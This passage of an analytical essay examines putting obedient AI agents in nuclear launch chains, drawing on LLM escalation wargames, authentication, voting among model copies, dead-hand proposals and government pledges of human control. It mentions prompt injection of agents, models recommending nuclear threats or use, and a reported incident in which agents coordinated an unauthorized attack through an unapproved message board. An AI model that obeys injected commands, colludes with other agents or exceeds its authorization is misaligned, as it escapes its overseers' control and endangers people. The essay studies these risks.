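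In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The two nuclear options together made up from 8% of answers for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these were threats. Nuclear use made up less than 2% of any model's answers, and Claude never recommended it. The models looked much more restrained than those in Payne's games, perhaps because Jensen and colleagues asked for one recommendation at a time, whereas Payne's models were playing to win over many turns. Outright refusals were rare. GLM gave the most unusable responses, just over 200, but only five refusals.

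All five answers agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts. The figure was 25% for DeepSeek and 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On 11%, its recommendations ranged from no escalation to a nuclear option.

An agreement rate of 43% can make the models look more erratic than they were. A model that gave its favorite answer 85% of the time would give five identical answers to only about 44% of prompts, because 0.85⁵ is about 0.44. Jensen and colleagues also introduced some of the variation deliberately, by reshuffling the options on every run and leaving the models' usual randomness on. A launch system could run with that randomness off, so that the same message nearly always produced the same response. But if a model was almost evenly split between two answers, a small change in the wording of a message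 or in the sensor data might still change its response.

A launch system must launch when properly ordered and must not launch otherwise. A proper order may never come in the system's lifetime, but the system has to refrain from launching all the time. Suppose an agent judges once a minute whether it has a valid order, or about 526,000 times a year. If it wrongly concludes once in a billion judgments that it has one, the chance of an unordered launch is about 1 in 1,900 a year. To reduce this to 1 in 100,000 a year, the rate assumed for people in the simple model of obedience, the agent could make this error only once in about 53 billion judgments.

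Engineers would avoid most of this exposure by activating the agent only when a message with a valid code arrives. Preventing unauthorized launches would then depend almost entirely on the code, and the agent's reliability would mainly affect whether a proper order is carried out.

Testing cannot easily establish reliability on this scale. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 100,000 trials, testers need about 300,000 consecutive trials without a failure, and the trials must resemble the conditions the agent would face in use. Jensen and colleagues collected about 48,000 answers from each model, an unusually large number for this field, but the answers were to multiple-choice questions.

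Gemini gave the most consistent answers about escalation, yet it also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model. DeepSeek was less consistent, and 78% of its nuclear answers came from prompts on which its answers varied between nuclear and non-nuclear options. If an inconsistent model is part of a launch chain, whoever gives the order cannot know what will happen. A consistent model is predictable, but if it is wrong about a certain kind of case, it will be wrong every time.

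### From role-play to a launch chain

In most of these experiments, the models played leaders or advisers. An obedient AI at the end of a launch chain would only carry out orders, so its opinion on whether a crisis called for a nuclear strike would be irrelevant as long as it obeyed. A model that recommends a strike in a fifth of all crises could, in principle, still never launch without an order.

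Touchent's game also rewarded force, since launching was always the winning move. A model that launched may simply have understood the rules. It may also behave differently if it believes a situation is real, and nobody can say in advance whether that would make it more careful. Jensen and colleagues did not compare their models' answers with human ones, so it is unclear whether a 23% rate of nuclear threats and use is higher or lower than human experts would have recommended.

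The products also differ, because a state would presumably train and test a launch system for that one purpose rather than use a commercial chatbot. Jensen and colleagues warn that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the models they tested. The launch system might not be a language model. A short conventional program can compare a code with a stored value and close a circuit the same way every time.

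That objection is strong, but it applies only to simple tasks. A short program can replace the crew member who turns a key, but not an officer who has to interpret a garbled message or decide whether the conditions of an advance instruction hold after communications fail. A state that automated only the simplest tasks would not need an AI agent, while one that automated the officer's work would need something closer to the systems in these experiments. The role-play evidence therefore matters more when the machine has more discretion.

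The experiments provide limited but useful evidence. The models tested had no fixed barrier against using nuclear weapons, and their choices shifted with features that a designer might think harmless, such as a deadline or the name of a country. When Jensen and colleagues made North Korea the decision-maker, the models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers, compared with about 10% for the United States. The researchers note that such differences may reflect real doctrine, and that their study cannot show whether a difference is a mistake. But any such influence would be a defect in a system that should respond only to valid orders.

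### Orders that only look genuine

Even if engineers solved all of this and built an agent that never exceeded its orders, it would still carry out a forged order that passed authentication.

In a digital signature scheme, the sender's device combines the message with a secret key to produce a signature, and the receiver checks it with a matching public key. Someone without the secret key has practically no chance of producing a valid signature, and changing a single digit of the message makes the signature invalid. A successful check therefore proves that somebody signed this exact message with the right key, but not that the leader signed it, that he acted freely, or that he still wants the order carried out.

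An attacker would target these gaps rather than the mathematics. He might steal the key, force the leader to use it, or tamper with the leader's device so that it signs a different message from the one on the screen. He might also record a genuine order and resend it later. Designers can block such repeats by giving each order a serial number or a short period of validity, but the receiver must then reject any order that arrives out of sequence or too late. In a nuclear war, with damaged links and clocks that no longer agree, such a strict rule could block a proper order, so the always/never dilemma also applies to the authentication system.

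Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection. They take in instructions and data as one stream of text, so they can treat a sentence inside a document as a command from the user. Developers train models to resist this, but no general cure is known. An agent that followed an injected command would not count as obedient, because the command is not an authenticated order. From the outside, though, the two failures might look the same.

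An agent with advance instructions is vulnerable even if nobody can forge its orders. If it has a standing order to retaliate once nuclear explosions have occurred and the capital has gone silent, an attacker could create those signs by feeding false readings to the sensors and cutting the communications links. The agent would then follow a genuine order exactly, but based on false information. A third country or a terrorist group that wanted two nuclear powers to fight would find this especially attractive.

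The victim of such a launch would have trouble telling that the other government hadn't ordered it. Payne's games included the same problem: only the side that had an accident knew it was one, while the opponent saw just the escalation. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and some models reasoned that they could exploit their own, for example by letting the enemy think them more reckless than they were. A real government could call its rival and explain that someone had hijacked its missiles. But a government that had launched on purpose would have good reason to say the same thing, and the rival would have only minutes to decide whether to believe it.

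The speed of machines makes the problem worse because it leaves a leader's staff less time to discover that an order did not come from him, although it may also give him longer to think. Human crews act slowly enough that someone might call to check the order before it is carried out.

### Copies with the same flaw

The obvious way to compensate for an unreliable machine is to use several and let them vote. This works well if their errors are independent. Suppose each of five copies makes the wrong decision once in 100 cases, either by launching without a proper order or by failing to launch when given one. The table shows how often the group errs under different voting rules. The last two columns assume that one error in ten has a common cause and affects all five copies at once.

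| Copies needed to launch | Wrongful launch, independent errors | Proper order missed, independent errors | Wrongful launch, some shared errors | Proper order missed, some shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy working alone | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Any one of five | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000 |
| All five | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 |
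| Any three of five | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

If copies of an AI agent make errors independently, majority voting nearly resolves the always/never dilemma, because it makes both kinds of failure a thousand times rarer. But if even a tenth of the errors are common to all copies, majority voting fails about 100 times as often as it would with independent errors, and adding more copies would barely help.

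Copies of one AI model with the same training and software updates would probably share far more than a tenth of their errors. Voting could remove some of the random variation that Jensen and colleagues saw in DeepSeek, since the copies would vary independently. It could not remove an effect like the one Touchent found, because a message in English would shift every copy that read it in the same direction.

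Human crews differ in temperament, experience and fatigue, so a crew that makes a mistake often makes it alone. Among machines, a flaw in one silo exists in all of them, and years of exercises may not reveal it if they never include the condition that triggers it. An enemy who discovered a message or sensor pattern that froze the agents could disable the whole arsenal without destroying any missiles, which is the kind of first strike the "always" demand exists to prevent.

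More than half of the agents in the Hugging Face incident joined the same unauthorized attack, and METR found that the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved. A designer who relies on copies to check one another therefore has to keep them from communicating, as well as worry about their shared training. Launch sites would be easier to isolate from one another than agents that need the internet for their work, but several copies in one command post might have to share data to do their jobs.

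Using models from different developers should help. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, 27 of the 28 possible pairs among the eight models gave measurably different patterns of answers. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the models' errors are independent. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when North Korea was the decision-maker, and no pair differed measurably in the scenarios about building nuclear weapons. Models from rival companies are trained on much of the same text, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

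Diversity also creates security risks, because each additional developer brings more people who could plant a hidden flaw or leak a secret. A single corrupt supplier could start a war if any one model can launch, or stop the country from ever firing its missiles if every model must agree. A majority rule guards against both, but it needs at least three models that a state trusts with its nuclear weapons, and no developer has yet shown that it can build such a model.

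## How guaranteed execution changes threats and leaders' choices

Nuclear weapons affect other governments mostly through threats. If a state managed to build launch agents it could trust, its rivals would have to reconsider which of its threats were real, and its leader would have to decide how much freedom to keep.

### Why a rival discounts a threat

A threat is credible if the rival sees a real chance that the state will carry it out. A nuclear threat ends in a strike only if the leader gives the order and his forces obey it. If r is the chance that he gives the order once the rival has crossed his red line, and e is the chance that his forces then carry it out, the chance of a strike is r × e.

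The possibility that officers will refuse lowers e, the chance that a launch order is carried out, so a rival that expects them to hesitate will take the threat less seriously. An obedient AI that works perfectly raises e to 1 but does not change r, the chance that the leader gives the order. An automatic launcher, a machine that fires without further orders once it detects a preset condition, makes r irrelevant.

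Suppose a leader who has invaded a neighbor threatens to retaliate for any nuclear attack, and also threatens a nuclear strike on anyone who defends the neighbor. He would almost certainly order the retaliation, and most officers would obey. He would probably not order the strike on the neighbor's defenders, because it would invite retaliation against his own country, and many officers might balk at it. The numbers in the table are invented.

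| Threat | Leader gives the order | People carry it out | Chance of a strike with people | With obedient AI | With an automatic launcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation for a nuclear attack | 90% | 90% | 81% | 90% | Near 100% |
| Strike on the neighbor's defenders | 10% | 50% | 5% | 10% | Near 100% |

Obedience strengthens both threats, but it strengthens the aggressive one proportionally more, because officers were more likely to stop that strike. The same goes for a threat to strike first. Doubling a small chance of a strike can change a rival's decision. For example, a rival that would lose 15 times as much from a strike as it could gain by crossing the line might sensibly accept a 5% risk but not a 10% one.

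Guaranteed obedience would add little to a large arsenal's threat of retaliation, because backup crews can launch the missiles of a crew that refuses, and fire from a single submarine would be a disaster for the attacker. Obedience would matter more to a state with a handful of launchers, because one reluctant commander might control a large share of them.

Guaranteed execution also adds little when the rival doubts the leader rather than his officers. Schwartz and Horowitz recall that the French president Charles de Gaulle questioned whether the United States would "trade New York for Paris". He doubted that an American president would give the order, so more obedient missile crews would not have reassured him. Rivals doubt threats even more when they are made for conquest. In 1999 Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear arsenal would make India accept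 the new situation, but India fought back.

### Tying the leader's hands

A leader can make a threat credible, even when carrying it out would be ruinous, by giving up the choice of whether to do so. Strategists call this tying his hands. In a game of chicken, two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window will win, provided the other driver sees him do it. An automatic launcher likewise takes the choice to launch away from the leader. An obedient agent leaves him that choice, as better steering would leave a driver free to swerve, so it gives the adversary no extra reason to back down.

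Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, recounts that Thomas Schelling imagined a "little black box" that its owner switches on and then cannot stop. Every day until the other side gives in, the box has some chance of starting a war. If the daily chance were 1 in 1,000, the risk would reach about 3% after a month and 31% after a year. Schelling reasoned that the more automatic the device, "the less incentive the enemy has to test my intentions". Johnson adds that giving in to a machine may hurt pride less than giving in to a person, because the contest is no longer one of wills.

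Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, described an extreme form of guaranteed retaliation in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). His hypothetical doomsday machine was a computer connected to sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded there, the machine would destroy all human life. Kahn thought it would frighten an enemy and leave little doubt that retaliation would follow, but he rejected it because nobody could control it, and everyone would die if deterrence or the sensors failed even once.

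An obedient AI can look like an automatic launcher if the leader gives it a standing order, such as to launch if enemy troops cross a river. But it would also obey a later order to cancel, so he can back down as long as he can reach it. To bind himself, he would have to tell it to ignore his later orders, or destroy the codes he needs to cancel, and then persuade his rival that he had done so. If he dies or loses contact, nobody can cancel the order, and the AI behaves exactly like an automatic launcher.

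Obedience would also take away a cruder way of frightening a rival, which is to raise the risk that a leader's own forces start a war without him. Schelling described two mountain climbers tied together. One wants something from the other and can't credibly threaten to jump, but he can move closer to the edge, where he might slip and kill them both. Governments create a similar risk when they put nuclear forces on alert or give launch authority to officers who might use it without permission. Obedient agents would not launch without an order, so a leader who had them could still threaten to order a strike but could no longer use that risk to frighten a rival.

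Obedient AI makes a nuclear threat stronger if the rival was counting on someone to refuse the order to fire, but weaker if the rival feared that someone might fire without orders. Which effect is larger depends on the country.

### Three experiments on a Russian threat

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more convincing in *Delegating Destruction*, an article in the journal *International Organization*. They ran three survey experiments in the United Kingdom and preregistered them, recording their hypotheses in advance.

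The story is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, he would make the final decision himself. In the other, he announces that AI systems will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft, so a computer would make the final decision. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order and, in the automated version, that the system is on.

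The first experiment, in September 2023, used 800 UK citizens, each of whom read one version. The second, in February 2024, used about 1,060 and left out the sentences about who had the final say, because a real system might include an override. The third, in October 2024, used 117 members of Parliament. Because this sample was so small, Schwartz and Horowitz showed each member both versions, in random order.

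The table shows how answers changed when the threat was automated.

| Sample | Expected chance of a strike if NATO crosses the line | Support for crossing the line | Expected chance of an accidental strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens | Up 12.3 points | Down | Up over 13 points |
| About 1,060 citizens | Up | No significant change | Up |
| 117 members of Parliament | No significant change | Down about 9 points | No significant change |

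In the first sample, 20% strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when it was not. Even so, between 42% and 47% still supported crossing it, perhaps because Britain has promised to defend Estonia and some people thought Putin was bluffing.

The public results are fairly good evidence that people find an automated threat more believable, since the effect appeared twice and held with the milder wording. The results from members of Parliament are harder to interpret. They put the chance of a Russian strike at about 39% in both versions, yet they were less willing to risk it when a machine was in charge. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimate for the machine, which nobody can bargain with, or may have thought that backing down from it would be easier to explain to voters. Some may instead have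 guessed what the researchers expected, since they read both versions. Schwartz and Horowitz cite evidence that this kind of design is sound, but a sample of 117 leaves a good deal of room for chance.

The answers about accidents raise a problem for the theory. A red line gives a rival a reason to stay behind it only if crossing it makes a strike more likely. In the first experiment, automation raised the expected chance of a strike by about 12 points if NATO crossed the line, but it raised the expected chance of an accidental strike by about 13 points even if NATO did not. On average, then, automation did not widen the gap in expected danger between crossing the line and staying behind it. Schwartz and Horowitz think fear of an accident could persuade a target to give in. That would make sense if giving in got the machine switched off, as with Schelling's box, but Putin did not promise that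 when he made his threat in the story.

The experiments also don't test obedience. Neither version mentions Russian officers who might refuse an order, so the experiments compare a leader who keeps the launch decision with one who hands it to an automatic launcher. The results show only how automatic launch might affect a threat. Testing obedience would require comparing a version in which the generals waver with one in which machines have replaced them.

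A separate group read a vaguer Russian threat that did not explicitly mention nuclear use. Compared with that group, people who read the automated threat saw Russia as more dangerous, supported military spending more and supported nuclear disarmament less. These differences largely disappear when the comparison is with an explicit nuclear threat under Putin's control, so they probably came from the nuclear threat rather than the automation.

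Answering a questionnaire about Estonia is also very different from governing during a war. The respondents had no intelligence briefings to debate and no contact with allies. Most importantly, the story presented it as fact that the machine was real and running, while a government at war would have to work that out for itself.

### Believing that the machine is on

By August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz were giving more weight to the difficulty of proving that a launcher is automatic. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), they call their effects of 9 to 13 points "meaningful but modest". A state could hardly prove it had an automatic launcher by showing the source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. Rivals also know that leaders dislike giving up control, and that a leader who gains from claiming to have such a launcher has a reason to lie.

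They think some claims would still be believable. A leader who is losing a war may look desperate enough to rely on obedient AI, and a regime known to distrust its own generals may look willing to replace them with it. Spies or intercepted messages might partly confirm a claim. A public announcement also puts the leader's reputation at stake, although a leader caught lying once will have more trouble convincing others the next time.

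A rival who doubts that a leader has switched on an automatic launcher can still be more frightened than one who is completely confident that the leader's forces are obedient. In the invented example of a leader who threatens his neighbor's defenders, a human chain gives a 5% chance of a strike, or 10% if the rival is sure the forces are obedient. If the rival instead thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the leader has switched on an automatic launcher, which would be certain to strike, the overall chance rises to 24% (0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 5%).

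Obedient agents leave the leader free to decide whether to launch, but they could still matter for coercion. Once machines replace launch officers, a leader may be able to make launch automatic just by giving a standing order and removing the means to cancel it. A rival would have trouble seeing this change from outside. A leader could therefore claim falsely that he had given up the ability to stop a launch, and the claim would be more plausible than if human officers still had to carry out the order.

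Schwartz and Horowitz warn that a state might also be tempted to automate because it fears that an enemy will kill its leaders, or because it expects a sudden defeat in a conventional war sped up by AI. They do not recommend automation, and they list malfunction, hacking and excessive trust in computers among its dangers. They want NATO to rehearse its response to an automated threat instead of making one itself. They also advise nuclear states to strengthen the forces that would survive a first strike, since a country that can always retaliate has less need to automate.

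### The case for an American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, proposed such a machine for the United States in August 2019. Their argument, which Air University republished as *America Needs a Dead Hand*, is that newer weapons leave less time between detecting an attack and being hit, a change they call attack-time compression. They argued that any loss of decision time weakens deterrence, because an enemy may believe it can strike before the president responds. They concluded that the country might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019), this system would have "predetermined response decisions" and would itself detect an attack, decide how to respond and direct the response.

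An obedient agent would not resolve the fear that no order will come in time, because it would still wait for one.

The proposal drew mostly hostile responses. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied within weeks that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue". Another contributor to War on the Rocks, the website that had published the proposal, complained that the public debate consisted of "Terminator GIFs and exasperated tweets". Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, explained that the proposal's provocative title was meant to draw readers into a neglected subject. About five years later, he and McGiffin returned to the idea in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, citing China's nuclear expansion, Russia's threats during its invasion of Ukraine and North Korea's growing arsenal.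 They answered "We do not know" to the question of whether the present system would let a president decide on retaliation accurately and in time.

They have a point about the uncertainty, since no country has ever run its command system under nuclear attack. But replacing the president with a machine also replaces a known difficulty with several unknown ones. The main objections, set out in *Delegating Destruction*, are that designers have no real data on nuclear war with which to train the system, and that if it errs, it may act before anyone can correct it. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading contributed to a loss of around a trillion dollars in market value within minutes. Although the market recovered, the destruction of a city could not be undone.

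Much depends on when the machine takes over. By most accounts, Perimeter required signs of nuclear explosions and left the launch to duty officers. A system that responds before anything explodes would depend on warning sensors, with no officer to question a false alarm as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

American submarines could still retaliate after the silos were lost, but someone else would have to give the order if the president and his successors were dead. The case for a dead hand is strongest in that situation, although predelegation or protected command posts can pass on authority with much less risk. The argument would be harder to dismiss for a country with no submarines and a single vulnerable capital.

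### Wargames with a broken chain of command

Like Lowther and McGiffin, players in a long series of crisis games turned to automation, without anyone suggesting it. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran the games with 580 players in 115 teams, at places including the US Naval War College, Harvard, Norway and Argentina (*Hacking Nuclear Stability*, 2023). The players ranged from students to senior officials, and about one in six claimed nuclear expertise.

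Each team of four to six played the cabinet of a country called "Our State", which disputes a border region with an equally strong nuclear-armed neighbor. In the first scenario, the neighbor stirs up an uprising in the region and takes it over. In the second, the neighbor invades Our State itself and considers using nuclear weapons first. The teams had no live opponent. They wrote a plan for each scenario, and the players then filled in surveys about their reasons.

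The researchers varied only what the teams knew about cyber weapons. Some teams learned that the enemy could probably cut off their ability to launch nuclear weapons, for an unknown length of time. Others learned that they could do this to the enemy. A third group had both the cyber weapon and the vulnerability, and a fourth had neither.

No team used its arsenal early out of fear of losing it, although many strategists would expect a team with that fear to do so. No team used nuclear weapons at all in the first scenario, and 9% did in the second, all of which had the cyber weapon. Among players whose team had the weakness but not the cyber weapon, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said that the weakness made them more restrained, because they doubted that their weapons would work.

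Fearing this weakness, many teams gave launch authority to lower-level commanders or turned to automation. One team wrote that it would "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". The Atlantic's *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* reports that Schneider found automation more unsettling than delegation to officers, and that players chose it "with surprising regularity".

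Some plans went well beyond retaliation for a nuclear attack. One team told its commanders to respond with nuclear weapons to a successful attack on the command system, which in this game could mean a cyberattack that killed nobody. Another planned to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, would retaliate by itself if the enemy used nuclear weapons or if "we lose the war". This turned insurance against losing contact into a threat to use nuclear weapons over an ordinary military defeat. Both teams wanted the enemy to know about their plans.

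Schneider and colleagues deliberately gave the teams an extreme weakness, and they note that an attack exploiting it is unlikely to work unless a country's command system is highly centralized and has few backups. The players also did not have to live with a dead hand for years or explain a false alarm. The evidence about automation comes mainly from the teams' written plans, so it is a better guide to why people find automation appealing than to how often a real cabinet would choose it.

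The players had lost confidence in the link to their forces, and obedient agents would not repair that link. Nothing in the game gave them reason to distrust their officers. A leader who wants obedient agents fears instead that somebody will receive the order and ignore it.

### Leaders who fear their own officers

Dictators have the most reason for that fear. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Johnson argues that an authoritarian regime that fears a coup or foreign interference may automate its nuclear forces so that only a small circle of trusted officials needs to take part. He gives China, North Korea and Pakistan as examples. China keeps its warheads and missiles apart, and there is no evidence that it has authorized lower commanders to launch if its leaders are killed. Automation might let it keep that central control. Johnson expects democracies to be more reluctant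 to automate, because their leaders are accountable and have more stable relations with their armed forces.

In his AI Frontiers essay *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, Singer (2026) seems to say the opposite. He argues that no political leader would hand over the most important decision of his life, and that authoritarian leaders are the least likely to trust "anyone or anything other than themselves". In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can order a launch. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned AI for nuclear decisions.

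Separating the decision from its execution resolves most of the conflict between Johnson's and Singer's accounts. Johnson describes a ruler who distrusts his officers, and Singer describes one who distrusts anyone who might decide in his place. A ruler can easily distrust both, and an obedient AI would suit him because it would take the officers out of the chain of command and leave every decision with him. Singer writes that Chinese leaders "very much want machines that follow the orders of humans". The study he cites is about decisions, so it offers little evidence of whether China would like machines to carry them out, and a military might not advertise for such a system anyway.

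Johnson thinks that a regime that fears for its survival in a crisis may accept more and more automation of nuclear launch, while Singer thinks that no leader would give up the final choice. By the better-supported account, the Soviet leadership turned down a fully automatic trigger, as Singer would predict. But North Korea's 2022 law provides for an automatic strike if Kim Jong Un's command system is attacked. Kim gives up very little control by this, because he may already be dead when the provision applies, so a dictator who wants full control while he lives can also want guaranteed revenge after his death.

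Johnson's argument also has a weakness. Obedient agents protect a ruler against officers at the launch sites, but not against someone in the palace who seizes the codes. A ruler who recognizes this risk might prefer several rival generals who can each block the others.

Concentrating command also gives a foreign enemy a better target. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that highly centralized command nodes make a network more efficient but can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. A ruler who automates to avoid depending on his generals may therefore create the same kind of fragile system that led Schneider's players to turn to a dead hand.

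If a leader replaced the officers in his nuclear forces with obedient AI agents, neighboring countries might notice the change before he made any threat. A regime that stores its warheads apart from its missiles because it does not trust its officers is less ready to launch. With agents it trusted, it could keep the warheads on the missiles in peacetime and still feel safe from its own army. Other countries would then face an arsenal that could fire within minutes, and they would have less warning of an attack.

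Elected leaders have less to fear from coups, but some may also want fewer people between themselves and the missiles. Singer expects a public outcry against any plan to put AI in charge of nuclear decisions, and notes that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI almost all of the time. Automating the steps after the president's decision might attract far less attention. Schneider and colleagues report that the United States has set aside over $77 billion to replace analog equipment in its nuclear command system with digital technology. A program of that size could remove some of the people in the chain without anyone proposing a dead hand.

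## What promises of human control preserve

Most nuclear-armed governments have promised that humans will keep control of their nuclear weapons as AI spreads through their armed forces. The promises differ in wording, and hardly any are legally binding. The wording matters because a leader could replace all his officers with obedient machines and still technically keep some of these promises.

### What governments have promised

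President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima on November 16, 2024, and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Each government included the statement in its own account of the meeting. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control on Biden's National Security Council, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that he wouldn't call it an agreement, only a sign that both countries share an intent. It is a political statement with no treaty or inspectors behind it.

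The United States had already made a broader promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy. It committed to keep a human "in the loop" for every step critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who suggested such a pledge in 2021, told ChinaTalk that Defense Department officials found the idea weird, and that it got into the review almost because they had bigger things to worry about.

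France, the United Kingdom and the United States made a similar promise in a 2022 working paper for the United Nations, saying they would maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, points out that this paper does not mention AI. Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, also notes that the US government put the same language into a 2023 draft declaration on military AI and then removed it. The published declaration does not refer to nuclear weapons.

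In section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" (quoted in Hays 2026, *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists). The section names three safeguards: the working of the weapons, the checking of messages from command authorities, and the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution" of a president's decision. This is the only one of the promises that a legislature has written into law. However, Hays calls it a policy statement, and the word "should" guides the Pentagon without clearly forbidding any particular design.

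*Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes the national reports that Russia and the United States submitted to the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Russia wrote that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by its highest military and political leaders. The United States repeated its promise to keep a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions. The conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome.

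India told a UN disarmament debate on October 19, 2026, that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

These declarations cover six of the nine nuclear-armed states: China, France, India, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The number is sometimes given as seven, but it is unclear which declaration by Pakistan, Israel or North Korea would be the seventh.

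### The vote at the United Nations

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. It demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they contain AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution is not legally binding.

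The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations record, the opponents were six nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, North Korea and Israel) and Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against requirements very close to what they had promised, or would soon promise, on their own.

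They objected for reasons other than wanting machines to decide. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a paper from a Singapore research institute, reports that Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves before the General Assembly did. The three Western powers objected that the text left out the benefits of AI for nuclear command. Pakistan complained that it did not account for differences in how states run their command systems and how much they disclose about them. The United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI after supporting a similar one in 2024. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the US warning against "a global governance regime" with centralized control over the technology.

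A government may sincerely intend to keep humans in charge and still not want other countries to define what that means. But the vote shows how little the promises bind anyone. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the human-in-the-loop principle has no agreed definitions and no means of holding anyone accountable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that countries may also have no way to verify that a rival's nuclear weapons are under human control.

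Negotiations on conventional weapons have not gone much further. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that a UN conference on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with a pledge to discuss possible rules for another two years, although around 100 countries had backed regulation.

### Which people each wording protects

Shanahan and Kimball both describe an international consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in the "authorization or execution" of a nuclear launch. "Authorization" refers to the leader's decision, and "execution" to the work of the people who carry it out. What Biden and Xi affirmed is narrower, because they mentioned only the decision.

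The table shows which people each wording would keep in place, read literally.

| Wording | Warning staff and advisers | Leader | Officers who pass on the order | Launch crews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Decision to use" (Biden and Xi; India) | No | Yes | No | No |
| "Authorization or execution" (the supposed consensus) | No | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| "Informing and executing" (France, the UK and the US) | At least one person | Yes | At least one person | At least one person |
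| "Positive human actions in execution" (US statute) | No | Assumed | Probably | Probably |
| "Decisive role" for human judgment (Russia) | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| "Control and oversight" of command systems (General Assembly) | Oversight only | Yes | Oversight only | Oversight only |

Suppose a president orders a strike, and machines authenticate the order, transmit it and fire the missiles. This arrangement meets the wording that Biden and Xi used because a human made the decision, even though no second person had to agree to the strike or even know about it. The wording would also allow a machine to filter the warning and draft the recommendation, provided the president made the final choice.

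The phrase "informing and executing" is much better, because it covers work both before and after the decision. But it requires "a human", and one may be enough to satisfy it. A state could automate everything below the president except for a single officer who presses "transmit" whenever a valid order appears on his screen. If he sees only the order, he has no basis for doubting it.

Having a human in the loop can mean having three people in sequence who might each refuse a reckless order, one such person, or an officer who never refuses. The first arrangement stops far more reckless orders than the second, and the third stops none.

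Vaddi reads the statute's phrase "positive human actions" as requiring more than the other American and Chinese formulas. If a president delegated some nuclear decisions to a commander in the field, Vaddi thinks that commander would also have to take part in carrying them out. The word "positive" also seems to rule out a machine that launches unless somebody objects in time. Yet a soldier who turns a key because he has no permitted alternative has also taken a positive action, so the statute protects his job without giving him any discretion.

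McGuire told ChinaTalk that the United States gains little from automating its chain of command, because it can be confident that its people will follow a president's nuclear order. This is a good argument against an American dead hand. But if he is right, keeping officers in the chain preserves less doubt about whether an order would be obeyed than the promise of human control might suggest.

### When the human decision is made

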